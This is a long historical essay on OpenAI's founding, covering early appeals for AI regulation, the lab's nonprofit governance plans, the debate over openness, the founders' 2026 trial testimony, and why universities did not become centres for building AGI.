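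OpenAI had a chance to ask for rules directly on 30 November 2016, when Greg Brockman, its co-founder and chief technology officer, was one of four witnesses at a Senate subcommittee hearing called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, chaired the hearing. Route Fifty (2016) reported that the organisers billed it as the first congressional hearing on AI.

The senators mostly wanted to know how the United States could stay ahead. According to The Register (2016), Cruz opened by saying that the country had to remain a global leader as China and others invested, and senators then asked the witnesses how to keep it ahead of its competitors. The Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"* (2016) noted the senators' particular interest in removing barriers to innovation.

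In *Statement of Greg Brockman*, Brockman introduced OpenAI as a nonprofit that Altman and Musk chaired, then made three kinds of request to the government, none of them for regulation. He wanted the government to maintain or increase its funding for basic AI research, which was about $1.1 billion in unclassified money in 2015, and cited evidence that the best level of spending on basic research in general was two to four times the actual level. He also wanted public competitions and careful official monitoring, so that people could tell progress from hype, and regular meetings between industry and the White House's AI subcommittee.

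Brockman did urge developers to build in safety from the start, unlike the designers of the internet, who had added security as an afterthought. He mentioned an AI safety paper that OpenAI staff had written with others, and he told the senators that the field was moving from narrow systems to general ones. But the written statement contains nothing about human extinction or loss of control, although Altman had called SMI probably the greatest threat to humanity only 20 months earlier. The statement ends with the argument that the United States must lead in AI because the most powerful economy will eventually be the one that uses it most.

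| Altman's post, March 2015 | White House report, October 2016 | OpenAI's Senate statement, November 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Look for groups close to SMI anywhere in the world | Monitor AI worldwide and watch for milestones | Supports monitoring, and asks for forecasts and contests |
| Companies must show regulators what their systems can do | Voluntary contact with industry | Supports regular meetings |
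| Compulsory safeguards, and operating rules for the first SMI | None for general AI | No request |
| Money for groups that comply, especially for safety research | Money for research, including on long-term risks | More money for basic AI research |

Brockman asked mainly for things that the White House had already recommended. He may have recognised that a subcommittee looking for barriers to remove was a poor place to propose a new agency. Still, senators who relied on his written statement would not have learned that the heads of his organisation wanted AI regulated. He also requested money for AI research in general, not specifically for safety research.

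Brockman returned to Congress on 26 June 2018 to testify at a joint hearing of two House subcommittees (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). The chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, also testified. General AI was on the agenda by then, but more than three years after Altman's post, legislators were still learning what it was. The hearing's stated purpose was to understand the state of the technology, including how general AI differs from narrow AI and what research on it was under way (IPWatchdog, 2018).

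### Musk and the governors

Musk made his most prominent appeal on 15 July 2017, at a meeting of the National Governors Association in Rhode Island. Governor Brian Sandoval of Nevada asked him whether robots would take everyone's jobs. According to the transcript in the e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*, Musk said yes, but spent most of his answer on the danger AI posed to civilisation. He said that regulators normally act years after the harm, once there has been a public outcry and the industry has finished resisting, and that this would be too late with AI.

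He also argued for public rules on economic grounds. He said companies have to race to build AI because a competitor that has it will crush one that does not, and shareholders will demand more speed. No company can safely slow down alone, but a regulator can tell all of them to pause until it is satisfied that going on is safe. The same reasoning applies to nonprofit labs, including the one Musk then co-chaired, since they compete for the same researchers and can also fall behind.

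Higgins reported in *Arizona Governor Doug Ducey questions Musk over creation of new rules statement* that Musk called for a regulatory body to guide the development of AI. Ducey, a Republican governor who had worked to cut regulation in Arizona, told Musk he was surprised by his suggestion to regulate "before we know exactly what we're dealing with". John Hickenlooper, the Democratic governor of Colorado, was much more receptive. He said in an interview in KPBS's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that he had thought about Musk's warning more than anything else he heard that weekend, and that a group of governors from both parties might work through possible solutions.

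Both governors, one sceptical and one sympathetic, pressed Musk for specific guidance. He told them that government should first better understand what was happening in AI, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors*. In practice, this advice was close to Ducey's position.

Musk also met some of the governors privately, and Tesla's business came up. Tesla had asked for the meeting with John Bel Edwards of Louisiana, who had recently signed a law that the company said blocked it from selling cars in the state. The governors of Rhode Island and Connecticut confirmed that direct car sales came up in their meetings with him too. On car sales, the governors had a specific law to change and a trade association to bargain with, while on AI they had only a warning. They were also the wrong officials for most of what Musk wanted, since a single state could do little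 about a race between national and foreign companies.

Within three weeks, Korosec (2017) credited Musk with new pragmatism in an article headlined *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*. By September 2018, Musk had left OpenAI's board. He told Rogan that month that he had grown fatalistic, and that he had tried for years to get people to slow AI down and regulate it but "nobody listened". He then described the "obvious" first step he had proposed, a government committee that would gain insight before anyone made rules. The Obama administration had set up a similar subcommittee in May 2016, but it had a wider brief and no plan to move on to regulating AGI.

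### Did governments refuse, or did hardly anyone ask?

In Molo's version, Musk asked governments to act, they did nothing, and he helped to found a lab instead. The dates make this an unlikely explanation for OpenAI. Altman published his proposal as a blog post in the first week of March 2015 and was suggesting a lab to Musk by 25 May. Governments rarely answer even a formal petition in eleven weeks. OpenAI launched that December, ten months before the White House gave its view. The only possible refusal before the launch was in Musk's conversation with Obama, and Musk has never said that Obama refused anything.

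The evidence that governments were unwilling is better for later years. The White House considered the danger and decided that it should not drive policy. Ducey objected to early regulation, and the senators in Cruz's subcommittee were looking for rules to remove. A detailed bill would very probably have failed in Washington in 2016 or 2017. Leading researchers would have testified against its premise. Yann LeCun, for example, was telling reporters in the week of the governors' meeting that people who feared a robot takeover were projecting human drives onto machines. But nobody tested whether a bill would fail, because neither Altman nor Musk is known to have drafted one or found a sponsor for one.

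The technologists can fairly be defended for not proposing a safety standard, because nobody in 2015 knew how to make an advanced AI system safe. An official who asked what to inspect would have been shown programs that played Atari games. Musk told Rogan that some officials may not have known what to do about AI, which is understandable, since he did not know what to tell them. But Altman's first request, that companies working on SMI should regularly show a regulator what their systems could do, did not depend on solving the safety problem. The main difficulty was legally defining which companies it covered, and in 2015 there were very few candidates. It would have taken little effort and given officials the kind of early warning they said they wanted. Twenty months later, OpenAI appeared before a Senate subcommittee and asked for voluntary meetings instead.

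## Why did OpenAI's founders set up a private nonprofit in 2015?

On 25 May 2015, Altman emailed Musk the proposal that led to OpenAI. Over the next six months they considered several ways of organising the lab, and on 11 December they announced it as a nonprofit. The emails released from those months are better evidence of the founders' reasons than anything the founders have since told a court, because they weren't written to persuade a jury.

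### Altman's argument of 25 May

Altman's email is only a few sentences long. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduce the same text. As an argument, it runs like this:

1. Nobody can stop humanity from developing AI, or "almost definitely not".
2. If AI is coming anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first.
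3. Y Combinator could probably attract many of the 50 or so best researchers.
4. So perhaps Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI".

Some sort of nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the researchers would get "startup-like compensation" if the project worked.

Even if governments could not stop AI altogether, they might still slow it down or set conditions on how companies build it, and Altman had publicly asked them for such conditions eleven weeks earlier. The first premise therefore supports lobbying about as well as it supports building AI. Altman evidently meant to do both, since he promised in the same email that the lab would back regulation.

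The second premise leaves a bigger gap, because "someone other than Google" could also be a national laboratory, a group of universities or an international body like CERN. Altman proposed Y Combinator, which he ran, without saying why. His reason was probably practical. He could offer Y Combinator's name, contacts and office space himself, while a public laboratory would have needed funding from a legislature and probably years of persuasion.

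Altman also did not ask whether a new competitor would make Google hurry. Bostrom had warned about this kind of race in the book that Altman recommended. By February 2016 Musk wanted OpenAI to work with "a high sense of urgency", because he thought DeepMind's chance of success was rising every year. In Altman's defence, Google was already spending heavily, and one more small lab may not have changed its pace much. A second lab would also give the world an alternative if Google behaved badly, but this would help only if the second lab behaved better, so it mattered a lot who would control it.

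The US Army ran the original Manhattan Project, Congress paid for it, and the president decided how to use the bombs. Altman's proposed version involved no public money and gave officials no part in governing it. He borrowed only the name and the idea of gathering the best scientists in one place to get ahead of a rival. Hassabis similarly compared DeepMind, a private lab, to the government's Apollo programme.

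### From five trustees to a board of directors

Altman sent Musk a governance plan on 24 June. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". When it was not obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates, eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar, and Moskovitz. Seven to ten researchers would start work in a spare Y Combinator building in Mountain View. They would get a competitive salary and Y Combinator shares, so that their wealth would not depend on what they built. Whoever ran the team would probably not sit on the governing board.

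The last two provisions dealt with a real problem, since researchers who own shares in an AI lab can get rich by releasing its systems early. The choice of trustees was much less careful. All five came from the American technology business, and none was an AI researcher or a public official. Altman did not explain who would choose their successors or who could remove them, and the public would have no say in how the five used technology that was supposed to belong to the world.

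By October the plan had changed. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* describes an email in which Altman proposed a Safety Board, with himself and Musk as its first members and as many as three others joining over the following year. Altman called the board the "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. Musk replied that governance was "critical" and that he did not want to fund something that turned out to go in the wrong direction.

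On 20 November Altman sent a third version. The lab would be a Delaware nonprofit called YC AI. Altman, Musk and Ilya Sutskever would be directors, and the board would elect two outsiders by majority vote. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule.

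This rule would have been enforceable against employees, who could lose their jobs for breaking it, but it would have done little to restrain the board. Requiring a second approval protects people only if it comes from someone else, and here the directors who ran the lab would also approve its releases. The rule also covered releasing a system but not building one. It could keep a dangerous system away from outsiders who might misuse it, but Bostrom worried mainly about a system that its own builders could not control, which could do harm before anyone had decided to release it. DeepMind's founders had left a similar gap with an ethics board whose powers depended on AGI already existing.

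OpenAI's nonprofit form did bring some public oversight, because state attorneys general supervise charities and can act when directors misuse charitable assets. But this oversight mainly covers money and property, and it doesn't give anyone in government the power to decide which AI systems are safe to build.

Musk, OpenAI's largest donor, disliked the plan for other reasons. He replied within two hours, three weeks before the launch, that the lab should be independent of Y Combinator, and that paying people a nonprofit salary along with Y Combinator stock made their incentives less clear. He was leaning towards a for-profit company, writing that it would "probably" be better to have "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". A C corp is the ordinary American company with shareholders.

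He soon changed his mind. In another November email, which Field also describes, Musk proposed an "independent, pure play 501c3", meaning a charity under the US tax code. He still wanted it to eventually earn more than it spent and add the surplus to its reserves. Musk opens the email by praising a call with Greg Brockman, who thanked Musk for a call on 22 November, so Musk probably wrote it that day or soon after.

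Musk did not explain the change. Separating the lab from Y Combinator would have met one of his objections, but in the same email he suggested letting staff convert part of their pay into Y Combinator or SpaceX stock, which brought back the mixed incentives he had complained about. He seems to have cared a lot about the lab's independence and purpose but to have had no settled view about its legal form.

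The order of these emails matters because each side later quoted the one it preferred. OpenAI (2024) published the "C corp" email under a heading about the nonprofit "which Elon questioned". In that part of its account, it did not mention his later proposal for a charity. Altman and Musk filed the lab's papers as a nonprofit on 8 December.

### What the founders wanted from the nonprofit form

One of the two main reasons the founders gave for choosing a nonprofit was freedom from investors. Musk's draft of the launch announcement described a company "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns", and Altman's version added that OpenAI could therefore concentrate on doing as much good as possible.

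The other reason was recruitment, which the founders discussed openly with each other. Musk wrote on 8 December that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". Brockman had told him in November that the announcement mostly needed to appeal to researchers, or at least to the ones they hoped to hire. Brockman wanted the lab to enter the field "as a neutral group" that talked about humanity winning rather than any one company. A mission helped an employer that expected to be outbid. On launch day Altman was still raising the new staff's pay, but he reported that they were saying "bring on the deepmind offers", because DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side.

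These motives are compatible, since people who sincerely want to help humanity are often easier to recruit to an organisation that exists to do so. But a charity set up partly to compete for idealistic researchers may come under pressure to change once it needs something else.

Both reasons would also have applied to a university, which has no shareholders and which researchers would have seen as neutral more readily than a lab started by two well-known investors. But in the published emails from May to December 2015, the founders did not discuss a university institute, a government laboratory, a grant from a public research agency or an international project. They mentioned governments only as a possible source of rules. Musk came closest to discussing universities when he advised his new colleagues to look at brilliant people who had not yet finished their degrees.

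That silence is suggestive but not conclusive. The main collection has nothing between 24 June and 20 November, and the October exchange fills only part of the gap. The founders also talked by phone and in person. The lawsuit was about whether OpenAI could make a profit, so neither side had much reason to submit an email about, say, a laboratory at Stanford. Still, the four governance plans from those six months show that the founders thought a lot about structure, and all four were for private organisations. If they rejected a public design, they probably did so quickly and without much argument. The first mention of a government project in the released emails is from July 2017.

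### The theory that sharing AI makes it safe

The founders thought their lab could make AI safer by spreading its power among many people. In June Altman described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment", which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". Musk similarly wrote in his draft announcement that OpenAI would spread AI as an extension of "all individual human wills", so that its power would not become too concentrated.

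In March 2016, a fact-checker from *Wired* asked whether OpenAI wanted to put the most sophisticated AI possible into as many hands as possible. Brockman sent Musk a draft answer arguing that if many agents had "about the same capabilities", they could keep any one bad actor in check. He added that he did not claim to have all the answers. Musk approved the draft. The next month, Musk told his chief of staff that the founders had created OpenAI to make sure that no "one company or person" controlled AI's power.

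This balance-of-power theory addresses a real danger, which is that a company or a dictator with sole control of a very capable AI could dominate everyone else. It helps less against the danger that a system has the wrong goals and its owner cannot correct them, because giving everyone a copy of that system would multiply the problem.

It also fits awkwardly with Altman's original argument. Many agents can keep one another in check only if none of them gets far ahead, and in that case it matters less whether Google is first. Altman could reply that the leader's choices matter even when its lead is small, because Google might keep its AI to itself while OpenAI would share it. That reply works if a lead lasts for years and rivals have time to catch up, but not if the first AGI improves too fast for anyone to catch up, as Bostrom feared.

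OpenAI would also have to build the first AGI before it could share it, and a handful of people in one private organisation would control it until they shared it. The plan to prevent a concentration of power therefore depended on creating one and trusting those people to give it up.

### Scott Alexander's objection and Sutskever's reply

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, attacked the theory six days after the launch in an essay, "Should AI Be Open?". He imagined a race between a careful scientist, Dr. Good, and a careless one, Dr. Amoral. If both have the same published research, Dr. Amoral can finish first by skipping the extra work of making the AI safe. A careful team that was ahead could use its lead to do that work, but it would lose that lead if it published its research.

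Alexander's argument depends on a safe AI being harder to build than an unsafe one, and on a "hard takeoff", in which an AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it too quickly for anyone to respond. If AI improved slowly and were easy to control, many owners might keep one another in check, and Alexander accepted that openness would then make more sense. But the founders had started OpenAI because they feared that AI could be catastrophic, and openness does the most harm in the worst scenarios.

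The essay reached the founders on 2 January 2016, when someone whose name is redacted in the released copy emailed Musk a link to it. The sender warned that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" and might increase the danger. Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, and Sutskever replied within the hour.

He summarised the argument fairly, did not dispute it, and concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. The "Open" in the name, he wrote, meant that everyone should benefit from AI "after its built", but it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed, replying "Yup."

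Sutskever's answer is a sensible response to Alexander, but it gives up the mechanism that was supposed to make OpenAI safe. People cannot use an AI's benefits, such as cheap medicine or a free chatbot, to restrain the lab that owns it. They would need comparable systems of their own, which are harder to build if the lab keeps its science secret. Without that check, the public would have to rely on the judgement of OpenAI's directors.

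This was only a partial reversal. In June 2015 Altman already expected "an ongoing conversation" about what to open-source, and the November bylaw would have let the board hold back dangerous technology. Brockman also acknowledged in his draft for *Wired* that OpenAI might not immediately share something dangerous. The founders' private position was fairly consistent, and more guarded than Musk's promise in his draft announcement to spread AI technology "as broadly as possible".

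The theory may also help explain why a public project did not appeal to the founders. If a government had the only AGI, power would be at least as concentrated as if Google had it. But none of the founders made that argument in the 2015 emails, and a government could have published its research too.

### What the founders said under oath

Musk, Brockman and Altman all testified in the spring of 2026, and each had a reason to remember 2015 in a way that helped his side. Musk's case depended on the nonprofit having been a promise, while Altman and Brockman needed it to have been a starting point they were free to change. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims.

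Musk presented the nonprofit as a matter of principle. He testified that he could have started OpenAI as a for-profit company but "specifically chose not to", according to Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. Axios reported that he argued the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it.

The first statement matches his final position, since he proposed a charity in late November. The second is hard to reconcile with what he wrote at the time. He had suggested an ordinary company only days before proposing the charity. In December 2016 he told associates at his company Neuralink that making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move", because it lacked urgency. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) includes notes of a September 2017 call in which he was planning a move to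 a for-profit form and called it "absolutely vital" not to lose the "moral high ground". OpenAI chose which notes to publish, but they are consistent with his other emails.

Musk also qualified his testimony on this point, telling the court that a small for-profit subsidiary would have been acceptable "as long as the tail didn't wag the dog" (Quartz, 2026). He acknowledged that his AI company, xAI, is for-profit. When OpenAI's lawyer asked about the 2015 emails on a standard company, Musk complained that the questions were "designed to trick me" (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*).

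Musk traced OpenAI's founding to a quarrel with Google's co-founder Larry Page. According to Courthouse News, he said OpenAI would not have existed if Page had not called him a "speciesist", someone who prefers humans to digital life-forms. The story is plausible, and fear of Google recurs in the emails, although those between Musk and Altman from 2015 don't mention Page's remark. It explains why Musk wanted a rival to Google, but not why the rival should be a nonprofit.

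Musk also claimed to have come up with the idea and the name and to have recruited the key people. The emails suggest that the idea was Altman's. He proposed the lab on 25 May, and Musk answered with one line of mild interest. They may have discussed it earlier, but neither of them wrote as if they had. The origin of the name is less clear. Musk first suggested "Freemind", in contrast to what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach", and Altman suggested "Axon" or something related to Alan Turing. Someone thought of "OpenAI" in the next two weeks or so, and it could have been Musk.

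Both Musk and Brockman took credit for hiring Sutskever away from Google. Brockman testified that Sutskever kept committing and then wavering, and that Brockman got the final yes in a last-minute text message, according to Local News Matters. The emails from launch day fit Brockman's version better, because Musk was still waiting for the answer. He asked Altman whether Sutskever had "come back with a solid yes", and Altman replied, a little over an hour before the planned announcement, that Sutskever was "committed" and had just given his word. Musk had certainly helped, and that morning he offered to phone anyone who was still unsure.

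Altman and Brockman said much less about why they had wanted a nonprofit. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reported that Altman almost did not start OpenAI because Google seemed hopelessly far ahead. That fits with Musk telling the staff in December 2015 that they were "outgunned by a ridiculous margin", but Altman's email in May was much more confident. TechCentral.ie quotes Brockman telling the court that the mission was "about humanity as a whole". He also admitted that he never made the $100,000 donation he had pledged in 2015 to help attract other donors.

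Altman and Brockman both testified that they had never promised Musk to avoid a for-profit subsidiary, according to separate reports on each man in The Mendocino Voice (2026). Neither report gives either man's reasons for choosing a nonprofit in the first place. The 2015 emails contain no promise that the structure would be permanent, but Musk's draft for the launch included the sentence "we believe the goal and the structure are right", which Altman kept word for word in his own version.

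## Why did universities not become the place where advanced AI was built?

A university could have given OpenAI's founders the neutrality and freedom from shareholders they wanted. Between 2014 and 2016, Stanford, Cambridge and Berkeley started centres to study the long-term effects of AI or to make it safe, but none of the centres tried to build AGI.

### Centres for studying AI

Stanford came first, in December 2014, when it began hosting the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which Microsoft's Eric Horvitz designed. Horvitz (2016), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, said that the study's endowment would sustain it for as long as Stanford exists. About every five years, a new panel of experts is supposed to assess the state of AI and its influence on society. The first panel, of 17 people, published a report in September 2016 on how AI might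 change daily life in North American cities by 2030, in areas such as transport, healthcare and policing.

Cambridge announced the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence on 3 December 2015, eight days before OpenAI's launch. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, gave it £10 million (about $15 million) over ten years, according to *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015). That would pay for about ten postdoctoral posts, shared with Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. The centre was meant "to explore the opportunities and challenges to humanity" from AI (University of Cambridge, 2015). Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran CSER and helped develop the proposal, wrote that long-term AI safety would be at the centre's core, and he expected it to cover nearer problems too, such as autonomous weapons. Days earlier, Musk had wanted OpenAI to announce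 a $1 billion commitment, because he thought $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending.

Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which opened in 2016, was the most technical of the three. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote one of the most widely used AI textbooks, led it. Open Philanthropy (2016) recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years, and Russell estimated that the centre could spend up to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. Its researchers planned to work on AI safety. They would study how an AI system could learn from people's behaviour what they value, using sources such as text and video, and what a system should do when those values are inconsistent or when nobody can fully define a goal such as "health".

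Studying AGI without building it was a reasonable choice for people who feared it, since a new builder might bring the danger closer. OpenAI's leaders disagreed, writing in their April 2018 charter that OpenAI had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because safety and policy advocacy alone "would be insufficient". In their view, people who do not build advanced AI have little say in how it turns out. This argument supports building advanced AI but does not explain why that work could not be done at a university.

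### Could universities have paid enough?

On launch day Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone joining OpenAI. He had heard that DeepMind was "literally cornering people" at NIPS, a leading AI conference, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Brockman wrote in an email of 21 February 2016 that OpenAI had first offered its founding researchers $175,000 each, then added $100,000 the day after the launch and asked them to promise to ignore all counteroffers (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). He also listed what companies were paying or offering the people he wanted to hire.

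Universities paid far less. New assistant professors of computer science at public four-year institutions earned a little more than $85,000 on average in 2015–16, Inside Higher Ed reported. AAUP's *Average Salary, by Region, Category, and Academic Rank, 2015–16* gives an average of $141,980 for full professors of all subjects at doctoral universities in the Pacific states. Postdocs, who do research on temporary contracts after their doctorates, earned less. In computer science, they averaged about $49,800 at the top 12 American departments in 2006–07, according to CRA's *2006-2007 Taulbee Survey* (2008). CRA puts their median pay in 2025 at $67,000, so a postdoc in 2015 probably earned an amount in between.

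| Position | Yearly pay |
|---|---|
| Postdoc in computer science, 2015 | Probably $50,000 to $67,000 |
| New assistant professor of computer science, 2015–16 | A little over $85,000 |
| Full professor, all subjects, Pacific states, 2015–16 | $141,980 |
| OpenAI founding researcher, first offer | $175,000, plus Y Combinator stock |
| OpenAI founding researcher, after the launch | $275,000, plus Y Combinator stock |
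| Ian Goodfellow at Google | $165,000, plus $600,000 in stock |
| Andrew Tulloch at Facebook | $800,000, much of it in stock |
| Wojciech Zaremba, Facebook's spoken offer | About $1.25 million |

These figures exaggerate the gap somewhat. American academic salaries usually cover nine months, and professors can add summer pay and consulting fees. Brockman was also listing some of the most sought-after people in the field, and much of the companies' pay was stock that researchers would get only if they stayed. Still, OpenAI paid even its interns $9,000 a month, which Brockman considered below the market rate.

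Pay helps explain why university departments lost researchers to Google and Facebook, but it is less useful for explaining why OpenAI's founders did not go to a university, because OpenAI could not match the companies' pay either. Leaving OpenAI's stock aside, Zaremba, one of the founding researchers, passed up about $975,000 a year if Facebook's offer was firm. Taking a new professor's salary instead of OpenAI's would have cost him only another $190,000 a year. Still, OpenAI had trouble at this level of pay, and a university that paid less would have lost more people. Tulloch was close to accepting but worried about such a large cut, and in January 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI lost people "pretty much only on comp".

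A university could have paid more than it usually did. CRA's survey for 2006–07 includes a computer science professor who earned $255,900 for nine months' work. Paying a whole team of junior researchers that much would have been awkward when assistant professors working alongside them earned a third of it. The university would also have needed a much richer donor than most centres had. Berkeley's grant was about $1.1 million a year, enough to pay four people at OpenAI's rate. But OpenAI's donors were rich enough, and nothing in the founders' released emails suggests that university pay scales deterred them.

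### Did universities lack the compute?

By 2017 Sutskever thought universities were falling behind because of compute, but that this had only just begun. He explained why in two emails to Musk and Brockman.

In the first, on 12 June, Sutskever wrote that a lab can use compute to run many experiments at once or to run one big experiment quickly. He believed that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. For years, however, researchers could not spread a single experiment over many machines, so a large cluster only let a lab run more experiments of the same size. Google could therefore try more ideas at once than a university could, which Sutskever wrote was "not a great advantage."

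On 12 July Sutskever added a rule of thumb that breakthroughs in AI had always come from models that took seven to ten days to train. When an experiment takes longer, researchers struggle to keep everything in their heads, and when it takes less time, they use a bigger model. So the largest useful model is roughly the largest that a lab's fastest setup can train in ten days. As long as an experiment could run on only one machine, that limit was about the same for a doctoral student with a good computer as for Google with thousands of them. Sutskever concluded that academia had the same "effective compute" as industry until "very recently".

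Then several groups learned to combine hundreds of processors on a single experiment. Facebook had just shown that it could train an image-recognition model on 256 graphics processors, or GPUs, with speed rising almost in proportion to their number. A lab with a hundred machines could now run an experiment a hundred times as big in about the same time. Sutskever estimated that a lab now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times as large as before to compete. He also estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 GPUs, while OpenAI had 600.

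If he was right, compute can explain why universities did not catch up after 2017, but not the founders' choice in 2015, when a university lab would not have been at much of a disadvantage. Sutskever's view closer to the time supports this. In February 2016 he told Musk that nobody could build AI yet "because we lack key ideas", that top people produce such ideas, and that massive clusters "play a less important role".

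The claim of equal compute was probably slightly overstated. Sutskever was asking for thousands more GPUs when he made it, so he had a reason to present the change as sudden and urgent. In the same email he mentioned that DeepMind had rented 5,000 GPUs from Google Brain for AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go, which was far more than a university group could expect to get. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) dates the first models that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as their contemporaries to late 2015, just as OpenAI was starting. A well-informed founder could have foreseen the problem, but the founders' 2015 emails in the main released collection do not mention compute.

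A science can stay in universities even when its equipment is expensive. Governments paid for the accelerators at CERN, and university physicists use them. Sutskever compared compute to a particle accelerator, saying that physicists with too small a machine would have no chance of working out how the universe functions. But he concluded from the comparison that OpenAI would need large amounts of capital.

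Public bodies owned big computers at the time. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that governments and universities held about 60% of AI supercomputing performance in 2019, two years after Sutskever's emails, and about 15% by 2025. The true public share in 2019 was probably lower, since companies are less likely to publish details of their machines. Even so, the public sector had a lot of compute and used very little of it to train large general models. As of early 2024, the largest academic model of the kind behind chatbots and image generators was ProtT5-XXL, a protein model from 2020. Its developers used supercomputers at Oak Ridge, a US national laboratory, but Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that training it took less than 1% of the compute used for industry's largest model.

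### When the universities fell behind

On 31 January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, sent Musk a count of the papers each institution had submitted to ICLR, the top deep learning conference. Google had submitted 83. Berkeley, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and MIT came next, with 20 to 30 each. Musk forwarded the figures to OpenAI's leaders and warned that without drastic action everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance".

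In the same figures, those four universities together submitted between 80 and 120 papers, about as many as Google or more. No single university came close to Google, but academia as a whole was still producing a great deal of deep-learning research. Karpathy called the count an imperfect measure because some companies care less about publishing. Brockman replied that OpenAI, one such company, did not encourage its staff to write papers.

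Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson later measured the shift towards industry over two decades in a *Science* article. MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* summarises their conclusion that industry increasingly dominates computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers.

| Industry's share | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs from North American universities who went into industry | 21% in 2004 | Almost 70% in 2020 |
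| Papers at leading AI conferences with an industry co-author | 22% in 2000 | 38% in 2020 |
| The largest AI models | 11% in 2010 | 96% in 2021 |
| Time that industry, alone or with universities, held the best result on 20 benchmarks | 62% before 2017 | 91% since 2020 |

Academics kept writing most of the papers, but by 2021 they had almost stopped building the largest systems. Besiroglu and colleagues found a similar decline using a different measure, the share of notable models that ranked in the top quarter for compute among models of their time. University labs made about 65% of these models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Teams purely from industry had been dominant since 2017, which fits Sutskever's account well.

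But researchers had started leaving much earlier. Companies' hiring of AI professors from American universities rose eightfold after 2006, and companies helped produce most of the best benchmark results even before 2017. Universities were already losing people to industry when OpenAI's founders made their choice, and a few years later universities also lost the ability to run competitive experiments. Public funding did not keep up. On Canada's national computing platform for academics, demand for GPUs grew 25-fold from 2013, and in recent years the platform could meet only a fifth of it.

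The newest figures are even more lopsided. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable AI models from 2025, of which industry alone produced 87 and academia alone produced one. Between 2014 and 2025 Google made 191 and OpenAI 59, while Stanford and Tsinghua University in Beijing, the most productive universities, made 26 each. The number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22% from 2022 to 2024, and Stanford HAI found that all of the growth went to academia, although about 63% of the 2024 graduates still went into industry. Universities still build few notable models despite these extra researchers, which suggests that a shortage of people is no longer the main obstacle.

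### What academics thought of AGI

A university with a rich donor could have paid for the staff and compute to start an AGI lab in 2015. But it would also have needed a senior academic who wanted to run the lab, and few academics thought AGI was a serious goal.

The best evidence comes from AI100, because its leaders were prominent researchers whose job was to take a long view. Barbara Grosz of Harvard chaired its standing committee, and Peter Stone of the University of Texas chaired its first panel. In *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (2018), they wrote that a "general purpose AI" that could make any device more intelligent "remains science fiction". The panel had deliberately given little weight to views it considered too optimistic or too pessimistic. In January 2018, Brockman told Musk that he and Sutskever could persuade reputable people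 that AGI might arrive within ten years.

Grosz and Stone argued that driving a car and folding laundry may both look like intelligence, but they needed very different algorithms, and each application took years of specialised work. People who saw a machine do one therefore tended to overestimate how close it was to doing the other. General-purpose language models have since weakened this argument a great deal, but it was true of nearly every AI product in use in 2018.

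Their scepticism also reached the government. Grosz and Stone said the panel's work helped shape the White House's AI workshops and the reports that followed, including the October 2016 report that set aside long-term fears.

Some leading academics did take AGI seriously. In 2008, while Horvitz was its president, the field's main scientific society set up a panel on the long-term future of AI, with Bart Selman of Cornell as a co-chair. Horvitz (2014) recalled in *Reflections and Framing* that the panel had one group for near-term questions, one for law and ethics, and one for "more speculative long-term outcomes". Selman later joined Russell's centre. But Open Philanthropy knew of no other mainstream academic as senior as Russell who was as focused on the dangers of advanced AI. Sutskever and Brockman offered an explanation in September 2017, when they complained of experts who dismissed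 AI safety "because they don't really believe that they'll build AGI", and professors with that attitude would not have asked for a laboratory to build it in.

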